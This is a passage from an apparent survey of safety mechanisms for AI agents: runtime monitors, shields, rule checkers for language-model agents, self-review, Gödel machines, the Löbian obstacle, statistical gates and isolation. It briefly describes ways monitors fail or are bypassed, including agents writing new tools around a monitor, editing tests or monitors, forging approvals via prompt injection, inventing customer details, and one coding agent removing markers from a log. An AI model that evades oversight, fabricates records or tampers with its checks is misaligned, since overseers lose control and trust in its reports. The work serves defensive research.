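This rule lets one approval cover every later payment, which few companies would want. If each payment needs its own approval, the machine must return to its starting state after every approved payment. It then never reaches "satisfied", because an unapproved payment could always follow. Many practical rules work this way, so "undecided" is the normal verdict for a well-behaved system.

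### Which rules a monitor can enforce

"No payment before approval" is a safety property. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) define a safety property as a specification where every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In the second trace above, that beginning is "read invoice, payment". Safety properties can also involve timing, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

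By contrast, a monitor can never report a violation of "every request is eventually answered" from a finite trace, because a customer who has waited a week may still get an answer tomorrow. It can't report success either, because another request may arrive after the last answer. The requirement is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

Adding a deadline to an "eventually" rule turns it into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for a traffic rule that a car must move off within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. Its monitor starts a countdown of 100 steps of a tenth of a second each, cancels it when the car moves, and reports a violation if the time runs out. The deadline makes the rule stricter, since a car that moves off after eleven seconds breaks it but would satisfy the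 original "eventually".

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that if a monitor observes a program's steps and can only halt it, the monitor can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide from the steps so far, so if it halts one run after a certain beginning, it must halt every run with that beginning. The runs it forbids are therefore exactly those with a forbidden beginning, which makes the rule a safety property.

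Such a monitor can't even enforce every safety property. It can't enforce the green-light rule by halting the car, because a halted car breaks the rule. It also can't enforce a rule that compares different runs, such as "the assistant's emails would be the same whatever salaries the payroll file contained", because it observes only one run. Later researchers studied monitors that can enforce more properties because they can also hold back or insert actions. For example, a monitor could hold back an order until the matching payment arrives and then release both.

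### Shields

Blocking an action at the last moment may be too late. If the delivery robot is rolling towards a staircase, the monitor has to intervene while the robot can still stop. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore place a shield between the learner and its environment. They compute the shield in advance from the safety property and a simplified model of the environment, treating the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. The shield allows an action only if the learner can still stay safe afterwards.

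Suppose the robot's speed is a whole number of floor tiles per step. At each step it can speed up by one, slow down by one or keep the same speed, and then it moves. It is travelling at speed 2 and has four tiles left before the stairs.

| Choice | Tiles left after the move | Tiles then needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Forbids it |
| Stay at 2 | 2 | 1 | Allows it |
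| Slow to 1 | 3 | 0 | Allows it |

Speeding up would not take the robot over the edge at this step, but no later action could then prevent the fall. A monitor that checked only whether the next position was safe would have allowed the robot to speed up.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. Both methods restrict the learner as little as possible. The learner can still explore freely among the safe actions, so the shield also protects it during training, when an agent tries many bad actions.

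The simplified model must allow for everything the real environment can do. If the model covers only dry floors and the wheels slip on a wet one, the guarantee fails. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning (2026)* presents a toolkit that generates the model from a gridworld and computes the shield once, before training. One of its test worlds has a slippery floor beside lava, so the property concerns the probability of ending up in the lava, and the user sets a threshold for the shield. In another, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The toolkit computes this shield against the worst possible adversary, so the agent can learn its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

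### Simplex, and why limits on actions outlast the policy

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller runs the system until the system is about to leave the region from which the simple controller could still keep it safe. The simple controller then takes over.

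For the delivery robot, the complex controller could be a neural network and the simple one a program that brakes in a straight line. At 1.5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs 1.5² / 2 = 1.125 metres to stop. If the monitor checks five times a second, the robot can travel another 0.3 metres before the next check, so the simple controller must take over when a fixed obstacle is within about 1.43 metres. The engineers have to verify the brakes and this calculation, but not the neural network.

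Like the speed limiter that every version of the robot's program had to use, these limits still hold after the policy changes, because they are calculated without reference to the policy. They apply to a policy that has learned from poisoned rewards, and even to one that directs the robot towards the stairs. By contrast, the certified region of weights in Scrivens's experiments covers only policies close to the one tested.

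Run-time verification depends on every relevant action passing through the monitor. A self-modifying assistant that writes a new payment tool may bypass a monitor attached to the old one. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor, which requires isolating the monitor from the agent.

Language-model agents rarely have a fallback equivalent to the brakes. The closest option is often to hand the case to a person. Because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, monitors have to intervene before the tool call.

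### Rules for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule names a trigger, some conditions to check and a response. For example, when an assistant is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, a rule can make it ask the user first. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a prescribed action or have the model reconsider its plan. The program attaches to the scaffold and runs before each action, after each result and at the end of the task.

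They tested it in three domains:

- **Code.** They gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instruction, with 30 examples of each. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories the programs did not contain the fault that the instructions had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. Human reviewers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless.
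- **Household robots.** In a simulated home, the agent had been carrying out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.
- **Driving.** The rules prevented every violation in eight traffic scenarios.

Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds, while an average coding task took about 25 seconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test sets, so the results show that rules can stop hazards somebody has described, but are weaker evidence that rules can stop new ones.

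*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the order of events and to records in the tools' databases. Under one rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order.

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and asks the model for another. With an open-weights model, Agent-C can return to the tool name and regenerate from there, but with a commercial model it has to repeat the whole request. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never allows a call that makes a violation unavoidable.

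Whether an agent has followed a rule to close every file it opens can't be determined until the session ends. If the model stops with a file still open, Agent-C records that the session ended in error, but it can't guarantee that the model will close the file.

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the simulated customer requests something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each action against a written policy. The table shows the retail results for an agent running on Qwen3-32B.

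| Protection | Followed the policy | Followed it and finished the task | Caused harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |

The 100% is expected given the proof, so the number of finished tasks is more informative, and Agent-C more than doubled it. The comparison with AgentSpec is less certain because Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and because AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks with this model (38.7% against 35.8%).

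Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, gained less on ordinary tasks. It already followed the retail policy 93% of the time, and Agent-C raised the share of tasks it completed while following the policy from 76.5% to 80.5%. With adversarial customers, it caused harm in 5 of the 17 retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

Averaged over both domains, an ordinary task took the Qwen agent 333 seconds without protection, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, so most of the time it added probably came from the extra steps the agent took after a rejection.

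### Acting on a predicted violation

AgentSpec and Agent-C intervene when an action would break a rule. ProbGuard is designed to intervene earlier, by estimating how likely the agent is to break a rule later. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often the agent moved from one combination of facts to another in recorded runs. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one.

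Suppose a household robot has the stove on. From the kitchen, it next turns the stove off with probability 0.8 and leaves the room with probability 0.2. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. Let k be the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen and a the chance from outside. Then

k = 0.2a and a = 0.3 + 0.7k,

which gives k ≈ 0.07 and a ≈ 0.35. The robot's chance of remaining safe is about 93% in the kitchen and 65% outside. If the threshold for intervention is 90%, ProbGuard will act as soon as the robot leaves, although it has not yet broken any rule.

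In tests on simulated household tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early prevented most accidents but also kept it from doing most of its work. Warning it let it do far more of the work, but about one run in seven was still unsafe because the model could ignore the warning or fail to find a better plan.

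In a driving simulator, ProbGuard gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning with a threshold of 0.7, but it raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. In the household tests, calculating the probabilities took 430 milliseconds per decision. Storing them in advance reduced this to under 50 milliseconds.

Unlike a shield, ProbGuard depends on the agent's policy, because its frequencies come from recorded runs of the agent. ProbGuard does not update its model while the agent runs, so its predictions may be wrong if the agent has learned something new since the recordings. The estimates were also rough, because the researchers used only 30 recorded runs per task, while the formal accuracy guarantee for household tasks would have required at least 530.

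### The verifier tax

Blocking a forbidden action does not ensure that the agent will find a permitted way to do its job. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this by comparing three designs on τ-bench, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the first design, the model's tool calls took effect immediately. In the second, the model planned, proposed actions and verified each one before it took effect. The third also put the safety policy in the verifier's prompt. The same model played every role, so the verifier was a language model reviewing its own work, whereas Agent-C uses exact rules.

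When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway so the conversation could continue. The researchers ran 2,970 conversations and counted a task as safely completed only if the agent completed it without committing a violation. The table compares the first design with the third.

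| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Safely completed, verifier | Text processed with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.8 times as much |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as much |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as much |
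| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as much |

The extra computation is the "verifier tax". In the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet almost no task ended safely. The paper's introduction describes the 94.1% as a share of episodes, but its results section defines it as a share of proposed actions. If an agent has three proposals rejected and the fourth accepted, the interception rate therefore includes three successes, even if the fourth action was unsafe.

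Sah and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to agents' failure to recover. GPT-OSS-20B went on to succeed after 32% of the only 25 safety rejections in the airline tasks, and after none of the three in retail. Other figures in the paper suggest that recovery was only part of the problem. Over 95% of rejection streaks contained just one rejection, so the agent's next proposal usually passed. Conversations with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those without any error. Allowing more turns also helped little in a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B. Doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised retail success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and extending it to 80 added nothing.

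The larger problem was that the verifier was poorly placed to catch agents inventing customer details. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer declined to give any identifying details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account that nobody had verified. Invented details appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. The verifier's prompt instructed it to approve every customer search, because agents establish identity by searching, so it would have approved this one too. The 94.1% presumably leaves out most of these cases.

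Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session's records. This is a safety property, and a monitor like Agent-C could enforce something similar. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark also suggest that safety checks need not reduce safe completion, because agents finished more tasks within the policy under exact rules. The two studies used different models and somewhat different measures, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

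Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study and needs replication. The models in that study completed about a fifth of their tasks, so they may also be a poor guide to how current models respond to a rejection.

### Harmful sequences, false data and wrong rules

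A monitor that checks actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. If an assistant needs approval only for payments above €1,000, it can make ten payments of €900 to the same supplier without approval. A state machine that also stores the running total could enforce a daily limit of €2,000 and catch the third payment, but somebody would have to think of that rule first. Similarly, turning on the stove and leaving the kitchen are each harmless by themselves. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of existing monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. Agent-C's rules can span a whole session, but the designers still have to foresee the harmful sequence.

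Rules about consequences can cover more sequences of actions than rules about particular actions. For example, a shield can keep a robot off the stairs without listing every way to reach them. This requires a model of how actions lead to consequences, which engineers can write for wheels and brakes but not for everything an email might cause.

False observations can defeat a monitor even if its rules are correct. If the robot's shield takes its position from the same signal as the policy, an attacker who falsifies that signal corrupts the input to both. When the error has a known limit, the shield can allow for it. For example, if the position may be wrong by half a metre, the shield should apply the brakes at 1.93 metres instead of 1.43. Without such a limit, the monitor needs a second source of observations that the attacker can't reach.

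Software monitors have the same weakness. Agent-C assumes that the records it reads are consistent and that no other process is changing them. In its tests, the agent itself called a tool to record the customer's approval in the trace, so an agent that misunderstood the customer or obeyed a prompt injection could record an approval that nobody gave. The monitor would then treat the rule "no payment before approval" as satisfied. Taking the approval directly from a button that only the customer can press would be safer.

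One of Sah and colleagues' conversations shows the value of an independent record. A customer demanded a refund for a flight, claiming to have booked it ten hours earlier, and the agent planned to grant it. The verifier rejected the refund because the database recorded the booking as more than 24 hours old. The customer insisted, and the agent passed the case to a human.

If the specification is wrong, the monitor will enforce the wrong rule without any sign of a fault. This risk grows when language models translate the rules. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

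Other tests went better, but the model still made mistakes. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. About 96% of the actions these rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous ones. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Another rule did not cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. For a law that limits speed in fog or rain, the model wrote a rule that applied only in the fast lane.

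Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at writing Agent-C's retail rules. With its rules, a small Qwen agent achieved the same 100% compliance and 42.11% task completion as with the handwritten ones, although Claude had added unnecessary checks. The two sets of rules could still differ in situations that the benchmark doesn't contain. Ferrando argues that nobody should accept machine-written specifications without validation.

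Short example traces are an easy way to begin that validation. Suppose a model mistranslates "no payment before approval" as "an approval must follow every payment". The two formulas may look similar, since Agent-C would write one with Before and the other with After. But the trace "read invoice, payment, approval" breaks the intended rule and satisfies the mistaken one, so a manager who knows no logic could spot the error by seeing that the trace is accepted.

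## Reflective analysis, in which a system examines itself

In reflective analysis, a system checks its own code, state or reasoning and decides what to accept, reject or repair. This differs from an outside check, such as a manager testing a translated rule on a short trace.

Reflective analysis can use the same methods of checking as the other defences. If engineers calculate that an update can't make the delivery robot exceed walking pace, they are doing static analysis from outside. A separate controller that watches the wheels is an external run-time monitor. The analysis is reflective if the robot does the engineers' calculation on its own update and then decides whether to install it. The robot can check every change as it makes it, without waiting for anybody, but a fault in the robot may also make the check faulty.

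### From programming languages to self-criticism

Usage of the term varies. In programming, computational reflection means that a program can read a representation of itself and change its behaviour by changing that representation. Brian Cantwell Smith built a version of the language Lisp around this idea in 1982, and many common languages now support parts of it. A running Python program can list its own functions, read the source code of one and replace it. This gives the program access to itself but no standard for judging what it finds, so it can replace a good function with a bad one as easily as a bad one with a good one.

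Researchers who work on language-model agents usually use "reflection" to mean self-criticism. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. In the reflecting stage, the agent evaluates the outcome, looks for errors and conflicting goals, and asks a person to confirm when its confidence drops.

### The Gödel machine

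The strictest standard for self-examination is proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

The program starts with a part that acts in the world, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a part that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program, the known facts about the environment and the utility function, including the cost of computing time. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code. The machine then works as follows:

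1. The searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time according to a probability set at the start.
2. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Every line therefore follows from the axioms.
3. One of the programs proposes a rewrite and tries to prove that switching to it at a certain time t has a higher expected utility than not switching.
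4. If it succeeds before t, the machine waits until t and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Suppose a robot has a million computing steps left, and its route planner will use 100,000 of them. A new planner finds the same routes in half the steps and takes 200 steps to install. To justify switching, the robot only has to prove that the routes stay the same and that the 50,000 steps saved are worth more than the 200 used for installation. It doesn't have to calculate its total expected utility under either planner.

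Before switching to a rewrite, the machine compares switching with continuing to search. The value of continuing includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber proved that each switch is therefore at least as good as waiting for an alternative, provided that the axioms are consistent.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, and Gödel showed that every consistent formal system as strong as the machine's cannot prove some true statements. Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much without a proof either. His reply is too hasty, because engineers adopt many changes based on tests rather than proofs.

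Any mistake in the axioms also carries over to the proofs. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two input bits are both 1. A machine with that axiom and access to a delusion box could correctly prove that it should set those bits itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the delivery robot takes an action only if it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action is safe. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because a successor that it could predict completely would be little improvement. MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about such successors, which they call Vingean reflection. The robot needs a general argument:

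1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Every action the successor takes will therefore be safe.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that the argument fails at the middle step. To use that step, the robot needs T to prove "if T proves X, then X" for every statement X about safety. By Löb's theorem, stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), if T proves this for some X, then T also proves X itself. If T proved it for every X, T would therefore prove every X, including "it is safe to drive down the stairs". If T is consistent, the robot cannot use this argument to approve a successor, even an exact copy of itself.

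The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then X." Assume that T proves "if T proves X, then X". T can then reason as follows:

- Suppose T proves L. T can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts, T proves X.
- By the assumption, X is then true.
- So if T proves L, then X. That sentence is L, and T has just proved it.
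- Since T proves L, X follows.

Other systems have the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. Deriving the contradiction requires only three common assumptions about the agent: it knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows every theorem of the logic, and when it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

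The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. A faster route planner is useful whether or not the machine's later proofs are right, but a faster proof searcher is useful mainly because it finds more rewrites. To prove that those rewrites will be improvements, the machine would have to trust its own axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and doesn't give the machine a way to prove it.

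### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each generation to use a weaker system than the last. If the robot's system is T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses T alone. A robot that starts with ten layers of such axioms can have ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than its parent. The tenth has none of these axioms left, so it cannot approve a successor this way.

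Another approach is to stop the successor from acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that only helps to find proofs. The original agent checks each proof, as a host does with proof-carrying code, so it never has to trust the successor in general. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* similarly suggests assuming that the top level of the learning algorithm is fixed, while everything below it may become very capable. Under both proposals, the system cannot improve the fixed part.

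The 2013 paper also describes agents that act on what is "assertible", which has different rules from provability. Such an agent can endorse a successor that reasons the same way, but it gives up the ordinary guarantee that the statements it acts on are true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle while keeping a plausible account of human knowledge and belief. Any logic that allows sentences like L and escapes Löb's theorem must weaken at least one of the three assumptions, so its agents will sometimes miss a conclusion that a standard agent would draw.

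*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with expected utility. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

The first case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any plan that includes a self-modification can be replaced by one that produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later one.

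A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and may then have a reason to modify itself. Suppose it presses a red or green button, loses its memory of doing so, and presses again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, then pressing red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and pressing green only 0.2 × 10 = $2. It presses red, although it would prefer to change its code to press green both times. Demski and colleagues can prove that such an agent would not prefer to modify itself only if they assume that it never faces a problem like this, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They offer more limited assumptions as a start.

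*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. The obstacle therefore does not prevent a language-model agent from building a successor, since the agent needs no proof to do so. But it does show that a system's endorsement of itself can be little evidence of its soundness. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is sound. If T ever proved that everything it proves is true, this would be evidence against T.

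### Replacing proof with evidence

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Statistical Gödel Machine, which accepts a change to itself if tests show that the apparent improvement is unlikely to be luck. The gate that accepts or rejects changes is separate from the part that proposes them, so the machine is reflective only in the sense that the whole system tests its own changes. Because an accepted change stays in place and affects everything that follows, the gate limits the probability of ever accepting a harmful change, not just the probability for each test.

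Suppose this total error budget is 0.05. If the first test may use 0.025 and each later test half as much as the one before, the fifth may use about 0.0016. The probability of at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of these shares, which is never more than 0.05. A 2026 revision of the paper instead gives test number k a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The fifth test then gets about 0.0017, but the tenth gets about 0.00045, compared with 0.00005 under halving.

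A smaller share requires more evidence. Suppose the old and new versions of the delivery robot attempt the same n journeys. A journey scores 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the effect of chance, the true average is at least

observed average − 2 √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability 1 − δ. The gate accepts the new version if this lower limit is above zero. If the new version succeeds on ten percentage points more of the journeys, the gate needs 738 journeys when δ is 0.025 and 1,293 when δ is 0.0016. For a five-point improvement, it needs four times as many.

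The gate can also test a change by placing imaginary bets on it. It starts with a wealth of 1 and might stake a fifth of its wealth on each comparison, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the new version is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The gate can therefore check its wealth after every comparison and stop early. With δ = 0.05, it needs a wealth of 20 to accept the change, which takes at least 17 wins.

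The 2025 version was flawed because it carried the wealth over from one proposal to the next. If a good change raised the wealth to 30, a bad change could then lose a bet, reduce the wealth to 24 and still pass the threshold of 20. In the later simulations, the wealth starts again from 1 for each test.

### What the statistical gate achieved

In the 2025 experiments, the gate was used to accept or reject changes to the training settings of small learning systems. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it accepted one of ten proposals, after 30 paired training runs in which accuracy rose from 56.05% to 61.56%. On a larger image set, it rejected a change that gained 2.9 percentage points in short trials but lost 4.03 points in longer ones. It also rejected all eight changes to an agent that could already balance a pole almost perfectly.

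Some of the other results have not held up. The 2025 paper reported certified gains on a simulated moon landing and on CIFAR-10, an easier image set. In the revision, Wu and colleagues note that the published lower limits for both gains are below zero, so they do not support acceptance. The average improvements were positive, but there were too few runs for these tests to rule out luck.

The revision adds simulations in which the researchers know the true effect of each change. An agent receives 40 proposals, some helpful, some harmful and some with no effect. The table compares a gate that allows an error rate of 0.05 in each test with one that allows a total of 0.05 across all tests. Each row averages 2,000 runs.

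| Largest gain from one change | Error allowance | Runs with a mistaken acceptance | Useful changes accepted | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Total | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Total | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The total budget reduced the agent's improvement only slightly when the available gains were large, but by about three-quarters when they were small. It also prevented less harm than the table suggests, because nearly all the changes accepted by mistake had no effect. Under the per-test allowance, only 0.05% of runs included a harmful change.

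Full testing made a much larger difference in another experiment, in which the agent adjusted a program that calculates integrals. When the agent adopted changes after only a brief trial, 76.5% of runs included a harmful change, compared with none when it used either kind of full test.

Wu and colleagues also prove that if every test has a fixed maximum number of win-or-lose comparisons, an agent with a total budget of this kind will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. It eventually stops improving because the remaining shares of the budget are too small for the available evidence. Scrivens found a similar limit for gates that classify changes. The result does not cover every possible gate.

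All these guarantees assume that the test procedure is stable. If the agent can edit the tests, the gate's conclusion may be worthless even if its calculations are correct. This gate also doesn't limit how flexible the agent may become, unlike the two-part gate, which caps the agent's VC dimension.

### Language models that review themselves

Language models usually review their own work without a proof or an error budget. An unreliable review can still help. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and keeps trying until it accepts its own answer. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, about 82% of the answers it accepts will be correct. If it accepts 90% of both, that figure stays at 60%. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that self-checking is certain to help small models if the rate of checking errors is low enough.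 Real mistakes are harder to catch than those in the example above, because a model that misunderstood the question may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews the answer.

Wang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents*, tested self-review on programming tasks that invite common security flaws. The model first labels a piece of code safe or unsafe. If it labels the code unsafe, it receives security guidelines and similar past repairs, then rewrites the code. CodeQL, an external static analyser, then checks the result. For programs that compiled, the table gives the share with no detected flaw and the share that worked correctly.

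| Model | Secure, without review | Secure, with review | Correct, without review | Correct, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.7% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 83.7% | 94.9% | 86.7% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 97.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |

Security improved for all four models, but Qwen's programs became less reliable, and more of them failed to compile. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from self-examination, because the models also received guidelines and examples. By the fifth round, the stored examples were almost identical to the new tasks, with an average similarity of 0.98, so the models may partly have been reusing earlier solutions. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

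Models are also biased in favour of their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing.

A model's reports about its internal state are even less dependable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable settings. Some introspection is therefore possible, but a model's report of nothing unusual is little evidence that nothing is wrong.

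### Whether a corrupted system can judge itself

The central objection to reflective analysis is that a corrupted system may use the corrupted part to judge itself. Thompson's altered compiler is the classic case, since any inspection tool compiled with it could be altered too. The review system that Wang and colleagues built has a milder form of the problem. If the model labels a piece of code safe, the system stores it as a safe example without further checks, and a later review may rely on that example.

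Adding a separate reviewer avoids the circularity of self-examination only if the reviewer makes different mistakes. If an agent misses 30% of bad changes and an independent reviewer also misses 30%, only 9% will get past both. If both run on the same model, they may miss nearly the same 30%. Relying on the same evidence can also make their mistakes overlap. The security reviewer that Roesner and Kohno added to SICA initially approved the unsafe instruction because it relied on the tests that the attacker had poisoned.

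Misjudgement is less likely to corrupt evidence from running the code. Sengupta (2026) argues in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that agents that rely on their own judgement stop improving where that judgement fails. In Sengupta's system, the model reads a bug report and writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The system keeps only the tests that the original, faulty program fails. It then uses those tests to choose among repairs, and calculates the final score on a separate set of tests that the search never uses.

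On 52 tasks from SWE-bench, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each comparison is a single run, so chance could explain part of the gain. Sengupta left the statistical gate for self-modifications, which builds on the one by Wu and colleagues, out of these runs because it took too long. Running the tests doesn't completely remove the circularity, because a model that misreads the report may write a test for the wrong fault and a repair that passes it. Only the separate tests would then reveal the mistake.

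The reply to the objection therefore holds when the outside evidence reaches the gate without passing through the part being examined. CodeQL meets this condition if the agent can't edit CodeQL or its output. The log didn't meet it, because the coding agent was able to remove the markers from it.

Self-review is still useful without such evidence, because a system's objections to its own changes deserve more weight than its approval. A corrupted agent may well approve a corrupt change, but the poisoned SICA agent, for example, was right to object to its new instruction. A gate could let self-review block a change while always requiring outside evidence to accept one. This veto should cover only changes that the agent proposes, because an agent with a wrong goal would also object when its designers tried to correct it.

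## Isolation of the agent's core

A gate that requires outside evidence offers little protection if the agent can edit the gate or the evidence. Isolation prevents both the agent and outsiders from editing either one.

### Confinement and protection

Engineers isolate an agent either to stop it from affecting the outside world, which is confinement, or to stop anyone from altering its core, which is protection. An agent can have one without the other. A delivery robot locked in a test room is confined, but it may still be able to write to its own parcel counter. If the robot drives freely around the building instead, the separate motor controller that enforces its speed limit may still be protected.

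If an agent's sandbox fails, the protections on its core can fail too, and the reverse is also true. An agent that escapes from its sandbox may reach the server where its grader runs, and an agent that can rewrite its network rules can give itself access to systems outside the sandbox.

### The reference monitor

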